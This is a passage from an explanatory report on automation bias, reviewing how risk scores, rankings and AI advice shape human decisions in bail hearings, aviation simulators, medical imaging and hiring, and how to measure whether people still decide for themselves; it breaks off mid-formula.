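# Automation bias in AI decision support: how presentation shapes choices that people still formally make

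## What a decision-support system does and who then decides

A decision-support system is software that gives information, rankings, scores or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Judges use such systems when they set bail, doctors when they read scans, and banks and employers when they sort applications. The person formally has the final say but may contribute little to the decision. One of several reasons is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Researchers have studied it in pilots, radiologists, pathologists and medical students.

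### A bail decision in Utah

In Utah, a judge makes the first decision about an arrested person's release without meeting that person. The judge logs into an online system, reads a file and enters a decision. The file holds the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two (almost always from the arresting officer), and whatever the judge finds in an online search of criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). Neither the defence nor the prosecution gets to speak. Some files also hold a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment tool that scores the chance of future events such as missing court or reoffending. In four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues ran a trial that randomised, for each arrested person, whether the judge received this report.

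The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, converts the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. The Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* states explicitly that judges may disregard the recommendation. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges in the United States usually have this discretion and frequently ignore the advice.

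An override is a final decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The Utah judges overrode the tool in about half of the cases where they had its report. In 46.1% of these cases, they required cash bail when the tool had recommended simple release, and in another 5.6% they granted simple release against its recommendation.

The comparison group is more informative, because the researchers could work out what the tool would have recommended to judges who never saw it. Those judges departed from the unseen recommendation in 57.7% of cases. Their decisions show unaided judgment, which is what a person decides, or would decide, without the system's output. Seeing the report increased judges' agreement with the tool by a net six cases in a hundred. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a shift of 5.6 points in a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does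 AI help humans make better decisions?* Most of the agreement between judge and tool would have happened anyway, so a raw agreement rate is a poor measure of the tool's influence.

### Kinds of output

Decision-support tools produce different kinds of output, which leave the person different amounts of work. The PSA report combines information, scores and a recommended action, which are three of the kinds below. The ranking and the draft are invented for comparison.

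| Output | In a bail case | What the judge still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A list of past convictions and missed hearings | What they imply and what to do about it |
| Score | 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity | Whether the risk justifies bail, and whether bail would reduce it |
| Ranking | Tonight's arrestees in order of risk | Whether the order is right and where to draw the line |
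| Recommended action | Release with monitoring | Whether to accept |
| Draft decision | A finished order with reasons, written by a large language model (a model trained on text that answers, drafts and argues in ordinary language) | Whether to change anything |

The PSA's scoring formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning scores into recommendations. In the version that *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes, a matrix maps each pair of scores to a coloured cell, from green for the least restrictive conditions to red for the most. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the framework depends partly on a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. Two defendants with identical scores in different counties can therefore get different recommendations, and a judge who accepts one is also accepting a local policy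 choice.

People can read too much into even a bare score. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what happens if the court does *not* intervene, and people then read a high score as a reason to intervene. Suppose two defendants both score 6 for new crime. Cash bail would stop the first from offending, but the second will offend either way, so bail helps only in the first case. Bail may also lead some defendants to offend who would not have done so if released. A judge who relies on the score alone has not considered how bail would change what the defendant does.

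### Formal and effective authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. This report calls the second *effective authority*, meaning actual control over which option is chosen, whoever signs. Aghion and Tirole give the example of a chain of command in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives often dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

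In their model a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike from the outside, at least one of them very bad. Each can spend effort to find out which is which. The boss succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how well their interests coincide. She could refuse, but then she gets nothing, or has to pick blind and risk the very bad project. So she approves. Her expected payoff is

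EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own effort.

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The boss then makes the real choice in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows anything and nothing happens. The boss has formal authority in every case, and she is right to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposals, since she expects 0.776B before effort costs with them and 0.2B without them.

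In the model, the boss also has less reason to check when the adviser is better informed and better aligned. The marginal gain from a higher chance of being informed is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.28B in this example, compared with the full B for a boss without an adviser. Overload and urgency further discourage checking by making it harder. Plenty of "final human review" resembles Aghion and Tirole's example of outside members of a thesis jury, who wait for the finished document before getting involved and by then usually have to accept it.

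Software has no career interests, so for a risk tool α must instead describe how closely what the tool predicts matches what the judge has to weigh. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts missed hearings and new offences. The Utah Courts themselves note that even a short stay in jail can lead someone to lose a job, a home or custody of their children, and no score in the PSA report measures those harms.

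Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse how an organisation chooses whether an employee or an AI makes a decision. The AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims better, but an employee who won't make the decision has less reason to study the case. An organisation that needs that effort is more likely to let the employee decide, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

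Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the paper's four arrangements. In two, the AI is in charge: either it is good enough to replace people, or it errs often enough that they stay alert and catch its mistakes. In the other two, a person decides. An "augmentation" AI might rank loan or job applications and leave the lending or hiring to staff. An "antagonistic" AI produces results that staff dislike, which motivates them to research the case and argue back. A better AI can leave a firm worse off because people stop looking closely. This argument is theoretical and holds only as far as its assumptions about motivation do. But it gives a reason, separate from law or dignity, for keeping formal authority with a person. The authority is supposed to make that person attentive, though it has little effect when they expect to approve whatever arrives.

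### Automation bias and its neighbours

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes its definition of automation bias from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who described it as the errors people make when they use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of checking vigilantly. These include commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice despite available evidence against it, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

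Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available only if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with effort, have recognised that it contradicted the system. If the evidence is in a database that nobody could search in the time allowed, whoever designed the job is responsible for the error.

The bail case supplies an example of each error and of the things people confuse with them:

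- Commission error: the tool recommends release, and the judge signs without opening the officer's statement, which describes a threat to a witness.
- Omission error: the violence flag is off, so the judge skips the history search that would have turned up an assault missing from the tool's data.
- Complacency: after months of accurate reports the judge stops checking the inputs against the record, a lapse in monitoring that exists even on days when the report is right.
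- Anchoring, the pull of a first-seen value or draft on a later judgment: the report suggests bail of $5,000, the judge finds that too high and sets $4,000, where unaided the figure would have been $1,000.
- Justified trust: the judge relies on the missed-hearing score because local follow-up shows that it sorts people well and nothing in this file contradicts it.
- Algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's that performs at least as well: one recommended release ends in a new arrest, and the judge ignores the tool from then on, although its record is better than the judge's own.

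Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, regardless of the person's reasoning. Over-reliance is following the system when one's own judgment or a check would have led to a better decision, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that would have improved the decision. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, and algorithm aversion leads to under-reliance. Anchoring can contribute to over-reliance even when the person has no belief in machines. According to the Utah Courts, before the PSA many judges used a bail schedule, a printed list of standard sums for each charge. Those sums can also anchor a judge, so "unaided" in Utah did not mean free of outside influence.

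Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* from *strong* automation bias, a distinction their moral argument depends on. In the weak form, which they concede overlaps with complacency, the person never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person has taken in the evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, in one experiment they cite, pathologists gave up initially correct estimates for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assisted readings.

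### Steering without bias

A person can avoid every error in that list and still have little control over the outcome. For example, a hiring manager might receive the top ten of 300 ranked applications, read all ten carefully, disagree with the order, and pick the seventh. She has overridden the ranking, and she has shown no automation bias because nothing she saw contradicted the shortlist. But the other 290 applicants had already been excluded, and if the best candidate was ranked eleventh, reading the ten carefully would not have revealed it.

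In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses which part of what it has learned to pass on. They also distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The convictions in a PSA report are mostly hard, because the judge can look them up. A shortlist gives the manager hard information about the people on it but none about everyone else. Telling her to be more sceptical of the ten doesn't fill that gap, because she would need to see some of the other 290.

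Incentives can also lead people to defer to a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk tools were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour. They still preferred to use the tools because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

### Why the gap matters

The difference between weak and strong automation bias matters first for responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as a kind of negligence, because the official had a duty to look, could have done so, and didn't. The strong form, in which a person sees contrary evidence and defers to the system anyway, troubles them more. They argue that institutions keep a person in high-stakes decisions to exercise moral judgment about whoever is affected, and that this role carries a duty to justify the decision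 by reasons that bear on the case, such as a man's record or a patient's scan. Someone who defers in this way can offer only a reason about the system, namely that it has usually been right. That doesn't fulfil the duty, because the person was there to treat the output as open to challenge. They even say that such an error is morally worse than the same error by a machine to which someone had openly delegated the decision. That is a strong claim, but it has some merit, because open delegation at least makes clear where the decision came from.

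The affected person also has a harder time contesting the decision. In Utah the judge has the report within 24 hours of arrest, but defence lawyers can read it only once the prosecution files charges, typically three or four days after arrest. The PSA's factors and weights are public, so a lawyer can then catch a miscounted conviction, but cannot see how much the recommendation influenced the judge. If the judge's actual reason was that the tool is generally reliable, challenging the officer's statement will not help.

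Jovchevski and colleagues offer three arguments, of uneven strength, that automation bias can undermine the decider's own autonomy. The first is that people who defer may act against their own beliefs. A radiologist does this if she judges a lung nodule suspicious, because it has spiculated edges and the patient smokes, but still discharges the patient because the system classed the nodule as benign. Jovchevski and colleagues admit that this argument covers only people who are fairly sure of themselves. The second is that people who keep deferring as the system's errors accumulate seem to have stopped revising their trust in response to evidence. The third, which the researchers consider the strongest, is that workplaces can wear down people's sense of being entitled to decide, for example by demanding a long justification for every departure from the system. This argument is probably the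 most useful to someone designing a workplace. But it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that deference caused by institutional pressure is not automation bias, because the pressure does the same damage to someone who never trusted the system.

One objection to all this is that deferring to a better judge is simply reasonable, as people do with doctors and structural engineers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss does best to rubber-stamp, because insisting on her own choice would make her worse off. Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. They think that deference may be rational, and human intervention even undesirable, where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time.

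They disagree with the counter-view when the person has a specific reason for doubt. Their example is a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The AI scores the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data underrepresent gig workers, but defers because the system is usually accurate. If the decision proves wrong, they count it as biased however unsure the officer was, because the officer knew why the system's track record might not apply to this applicant. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute considerably. The remaining disagreement is partly factual and concerns whether the system makes better judgments than the person in the case at hand. In Dane County it apparently did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have tended to produce worse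 decisions than the judge's. To tell whether a judge's deference was reasonable, one also needs some knowledge of what the judge would have decided without the report, and a signed order doesn't provide that.

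## Why people follow wrong advice and when they resist it

Laboratory researchers can find out what people would decide unaided by having one group do a task with a system and another group do the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) did this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and researchers still build on their result.

### The flight simulator experiment

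*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the task. Its first study has the same design and number of participants as the 1999 paper. Eighty undergraduates each "flew" eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted, so an inattentive student missed the event. There were 100 such events.

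Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and said the other instruments were always accurate. The same screen showed everything the students needed to catch the aid's mistakes.

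| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed an average of 3% of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41%. (Skitka reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events, but her mean of 2.44 misses gives 59%.) The aided students made commission errors even more often than these omission errors, following about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

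The trade publication Aviation Today treated the gap as grounds for alarm about cockpit design in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Overall, though, students with the aid did better. They gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed, a net gain of about five. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA figures they did so only on the events where the aid failed. Whether eleven extra correct responses justify six new errors depends on the events, and the trade would be unacceptable if the six errors involved engine fires.

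### Shortcut, trust or attention

Researchers have three main explanations for why someone follows an instruction that a glance at a gauge would refute.

One explanation is that people use automated advice as a mental shortcut, because it saves them the effort of finding an answer themselves. If this is right, errors should fall when checking becomes easier or when something makes people check.

Another explanation is that people follow wrong advice because they believe the system is more accurate than it is. If so, we would expect people who doubt the system to resist it.

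The attention account holds that most operators have several things to do, so they turn their attention to whatever the automation does not seem to cover and miss its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional and decision-making mechanisms. On this view, errors should rise with workload, even among people who don't trust the automation much.

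None of these explanations fits the flight simulator data perfectly. Students with the aid underestimated its reliability on average, rating it about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% at giving instructions, when it was 94% reliable at both. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Within this group, students tended to make more commission errors if they thought that following the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) or felt that it let them off-load responsibility (0.66). But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

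The attention account also has a problem. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick, the aided students should have tracked the target better, but they showed no significant improvement. They also found the task just as difficult as the unaided students did.

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who all had the aid and worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance did help: students with this training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training had no effect on missed events. This makes sense, because students had no on-screen instruction to remind them of the warning when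 an event went unannounced.

### What trust leaves unexplained

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous decade, with 19,774 participants. Trust came up repeatedly as a cause of over-reliance. But in one of the larger medical studies in the review, an experiment by Küper and colleagues with 223 dermatologists, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on the system.

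Distrusting advice also does little to stop people from following it. Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but still relied on it. In a financial game with 319 players, Klingbeil and colleagues found that trust in the specific situation was associated with following advice more, while a general tendency to trust was associated with following it less. These findings contradict the claim that trust alone explains automation bias, which Romeo and Conti also reject.

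Their review cannot establish which of the other explanations is right. They treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, and some of the studies they collected measure agreement with wrong advice, while others measure whether people change their answers or how much weight they give to advice. They also left out preprints and conference papers. Kupfer and colleagues found some direct support for the shortcut explanation when they had 93 people select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

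The explanations fit together if one asks when a check seems worth making. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the system is wrong, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the effort of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

pL > c.

Trust makes people think an error is less likely. Workload and hurry make checking harder, and skill makes it easier. In the flight simulator, the chance of an error was about 18% and checking took only a glance, but the students were earning course credit and had almost nothing to lose from a mistake, so even a glance may have seemed like too much effort. Effort also matters after the check, because correcting an output takes work too.

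This is a simplification, and raising L does not reliably make people more sceptical. In a 40-person experiment by Sato and colleagues, people in the high-risk group trusted an alarm system more, although it was only 70% reliable. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not a significant factor. They also find little support for accountability as a remedy, but that question belongs in a discussion of workload, incentives and law.

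### Reliability and rare failures

People have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. In a systematic review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), Lyell and Coiera reported that people consistently made more automation bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Whether a more accurate tool reduces the errors that get through depends on how many its users still catch. Suppose a tool errs in 10 of 100 cases and its users catch 8 of the errors, while a better tool errs in 2 of 100 and its users, who have stopped checking, catch neither. Two errors get through either way. The better tool saves work but does not make the final decisions more accurate, and the people formally in charge no longer contribute to accuracy. If it erred in only 1 of 100 cases, it would be the safer choice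 even with no one checking. Anyone buying such a system therefore needs to know the error rate of the person and the tool together, which is also the reason to compare recruiters who use better and worse AI.

A high error rate also does not automatically protect people from following wrong advice. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 physicians to read electrocardiograms, sometimes with an automated diagnosis that was wrong half the time. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 84.9% to 41.7% among cardiology fellows, and from 86.4% to 27.4% among the other physicians. A tool that is right half the time deserves very little deference, but doctors first have to discover how often it is wrong, and they may learn of a particular wrong diagnosis only weeks later, or never.

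How much people rely on a system also depends on when they first see it make mistakes. Nourani and colleagues (2022) tested this with 116 participants. Those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the latter group underestimated what the system could do. A pilot project that starts with easy cases may therefore teach staff to rely on a tool before they have seen it fail.

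### Time pressure

The best recent test of time pressure with working professionals is a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In it, 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years of experience, each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working model, accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

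The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. Their average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, an expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. In 29 of these, the AI corrected the expert's mistake. In the other 38, the expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These are the reversals that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, and they give the 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues report. That rate is a share of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among readings where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

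Time pressure did not change the count, which was 19 of 280 with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. It did change how far the experts moved towards the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's advice and F is the final estimate. The value is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 35% scores 15/(5 + 15), or 0.75. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference.

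Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it). The evidence for this is weak, since each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied so widely within both that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The study also had nobody judge the images twice without the AI. Tumour cell estimates are notoriously inconsistent, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary second thoughts that happened to agree with the AI.

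Other experiments also found that time pressure makes people rely more on advice, though not for every task. Cao and colleagues (2023) separated the time people had before seeing an AI's suggestion from the time they had afterwards. People anchored more on the AI when they had less time afterwards, and more time beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgment. On spatial reasoning problems, however, people resisted the AI's suggestions even when rushed. Among older studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, one found that people depended more on automation under time pressure and another found that they depended on it less. A fixed countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

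### Professional experience

Experience gives people something to set against the advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Romeo and Conti report how accuracy fell when the suggestion was wrong:

| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
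|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, readers at all three experience levels were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at these cases would see no reason to value experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the cases wrong. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions somewhat overstates the harm, because accuracy with correct suggestions includes any help they gave.

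Experience protected the radiologists against commission errors, which here meant accepting a category that was too high, but omission errors were about equally common in all three groups. In a related study of visual search, Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that participants had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed a target than noticing a false alarm. Finding a missed target requires searching the whole image, not just checking a place the AI has marked.

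In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI also fell with experience, by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale. That gives a predicted difference of 0.18 between someone with under five years of experience and someone with over fifteen. Kücking and colleagues (2024) studied 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds and found that those with specific training in wound care, and those who made better unaided diagnoses, agreed less with false advice. Their result suggests that skill at the particular task matters more than job title. A hospital cannot assume that senior doctors will resist bad advice in a field they seldom practise.

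Experienced people can also trust a system too little. In Nourani's experiment, the order in which the system's mistakes appeared affected them more than it affected novices, and a bad first impression could leave them with lasting distrust.

### Familiarity with AI

Knowing about AI affects people's reliance on advice differently than knowing the task does. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least AI background tended to reject the advice, those with a moderate background relied on it too much, and those with the most background were the best calibrated. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger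 effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have.

The top of that curve needs to be read with caution because, as Kahn and colleagues note, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's two knowledge questions about AI correctly. Most of the "AI background" score came from experience with AI tools and having heard or read about AI. The result may show that comfort with the technology matters, but it provides little evidence about the effect of real technical knowledge.

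In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, where people could verify the answer themselves, the comparison group switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. When the researchers counted only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for skill, age, sex and views of AI, they estimated rates of 18.2% for the comparison group and 8.3% for the cadets.

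The researchers' analysis doesn't support familiarity with AI as the reason for the gap between the cadets and the public, although the cadets scored much higher on knowledge of AI and experience with it. Once the researchers separated the two groups, AI background had no significant relation to following wrong advice, and neither did trust in AI. Something else about the cadets, or about how they came to take part, may explain the gap. They were better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to stand by their first answers. The analysis adjusts for this, but five practice images are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar to everyone in that time.

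More encouragingly for military training, the cadets gave more weight to advisers described as better tested, as a sensible person should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser, whether human or AI, as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made no significant difference to the matched public.

### Advice from language models

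A risk tool gives a number or a label, but a large language model can also give reasons, so a wrong answer may come with a fluent argument that also has to be checked. Most of the evidence so far comes from simpler systems. Romeo and Conti's table of 35 studies lists alerts, scores and dashboards but no language models.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little reasoning of one's own. In their experiments, people solved reasoning problems with a chatbot available, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were correct. Compared with people working alone, they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The flight simulator students had shown the same pattern a generation earlier. The first answer that comes to mind on these reasoning problems is usually wrong, so people who skip the reasoning have little else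 to help them catch a chatbot's error. Professionals can draw on years of similar cases, so the results may not apply directly to them.

A randomised trial in 2025 tested physicians who had all completed training in AI. Those who received language model advice containing deliberate errors diagnosed less accurately than those who received advice without those errors. This is evidence against relying on AI training as the only safeguard. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

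### People who reject good advice

Many people resist automated advice. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion" with experiments in which people watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes. Many then preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. People seem less willing to forgive an error when a machine makes it than when a human does.

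Relying too little on a system can be as dangerous as deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead.

People discount advice from humans as well as machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when 50% would usually be the rational choice for independent advice of good quality. The pathologists in their own study moved about half of the way. That is a large shift, but not obviously too large, given that the AI improved their accuracy. However, they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less far, which suggests some over-reliance.

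The West Point comparison probably overstates people's aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, several times the rate at which either group followed wrong advice. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which should have removed about half of the trials with AI advice. But 702 people saw five easier images each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which makes about 1,560 such trials before any were removed. The reported number is 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, and people who kept that answer would be counted as rejecting good advice.

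### Selective agreement

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) raise a different challenge, that people may follow advice when it suits them. In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. They deferred no more to the algorithm than to the human expert. In the second experiment, though, they were more inclined to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than a similar score for a teacher with a Dutch one. The researchers call this selective adherence. It did not recur in the third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the benefits system.

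Romeo and Conti found two more studies with similar findings. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations that either matched or contradicted the officers' own view of an incident, and Bashkirova and Krpan ran a comparable study with 114 participants making mental health diagnoses. Both teams found confirmation bias rather than automation bias, as people accepted the recommendations that matched their own view and doubted the rest.

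Automation bias has two meanings, which partly explains the conflict with the earlier experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a human who gives the same advice. Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong advice that they thought came from a machine, but they might have followed a person just as readily. Studies that compare the two sources disagree. Klingbeil's players relied more on advice labeled as AI, while the cadets and the matched public did not treat the AI significantly differently from the human analyst. Whether a human adviser would have done the same damage matters less to someone designing a decision process.

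Romeo and Conti object that confirmation bias can't explain people who express reluctance about an AI and then follow its wrong advice, as Gaube's radiologists did. The objection is fair, and confirmation bias also can't explain a student who presses a button when an accurate gauge shows there is no need to. But selective agreement causes harm that a test for deference would miss. A tool can give equally accurate scores to two groups, but if officials accept one group's unfavorable scores and question the other's, the decisions will still be unequal. A high override rate would not reveal the problem, because officials apply their preferences through the overrides.

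### Which conditions are well supported

The evidence is strongest that wrong advice does harm, an effect found among students, radiologists and cardiologists. There is also good evidence that people skilled at the task make fewer commission errors, though they still make some. A systematic review and a plausible mechanism support the claim that constant reliability makes people less watchful. This does not mean that a less reliable tool would produce better decisions.

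Time pressure probably makes people more likely to follow advice, but the evidence conflicts on whether it makes them abandon correct answers more often. Familiarity with AI is the most doubtful protection, because the curve from the large survey depends on a limited measure of knowledge and the West Point comparison shows no independent effect of familiarity. Researchers still disagree about whether people defer more to machines than to human advisers, and about how common selective agreement is among officials.

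Many of these disputes persist because researchers count different things. For the same cadets, the rate of following wrong advice is 3.9% or 8.3%, depending on which trials researchers include in the denominator and which adjustments they make.

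## How to measure whether people still decide for themselves

In an imaginary example, a clerk approves or rejects 1,000 applications for a benefit. For each one, the clerk writes down an answer, sees a system's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. A panel later works out the correct answers. An organisation could collect the same counts from real decisions.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Clerk switches to the system's answer | Correct final decisions |
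|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 740 | 0 | 740 |
| Only the system | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Only the clerk | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 890 |

Alone, the clerk would have been right in 740 + 60 = 800 cases (80%), and the system in 740 + 160 = 900 (90%). With the system's help, the clerk is right in 89% of cases.

The clerk and the system agreed from the start in 740 + 40 = 780 cases. Adding the 150 cases where the clerk switched to the system's answer makes 930, so the final decisions agree with the system 93% of the time.

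### Why 93% agreement proves nothing

In 780 of the 930 cases where the clerk agreed with the advice, the clerk had already made the same decision before seeing it. The 93% agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that the clerk rubber-stamps the advice.

The figure is also poor evidence that the clerk uses the system well. Imagine two colleagues who start with the same answers as the clerk and also switch 150 times. One switches only where the system is right and finishes with 950 correct decisions. The other abandons all 60 correct answers where the system is wrong, switches in only 90 of the 160 cases where doing so would fix a mistake, and finishes with 830. All three people agree with the system in 93% of cases and override it in the other 70, but their accuracy ranges from 83% to 95%.

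Accuracy alone is also misleading. If a manager ordered the clerk to accept every recommendation, accuracy would rise from 89% to 90%, but the clerk would go from catching 30 system errors to catching none. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn that a change to a system can improve decisions just by making people follow it more, without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

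### Four measures and their denominators

The switch rate leaves out the cases where there was nothing to switch:

switch rate = switches to the system's answer / initial disagreements = 150/220 = 68%.

This comes closest to measuring effective authority, because it covers only the cases where the clerk and the system initially disagreed. In 68% of them, the final decision followed the system's recommendation. Figures from different studies may not be comparable, though, because their denominators differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides by initial disagreements, as here. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) divides by all recommendations, which would turn the clerk's 68% into 15%.

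For amounts and estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I),

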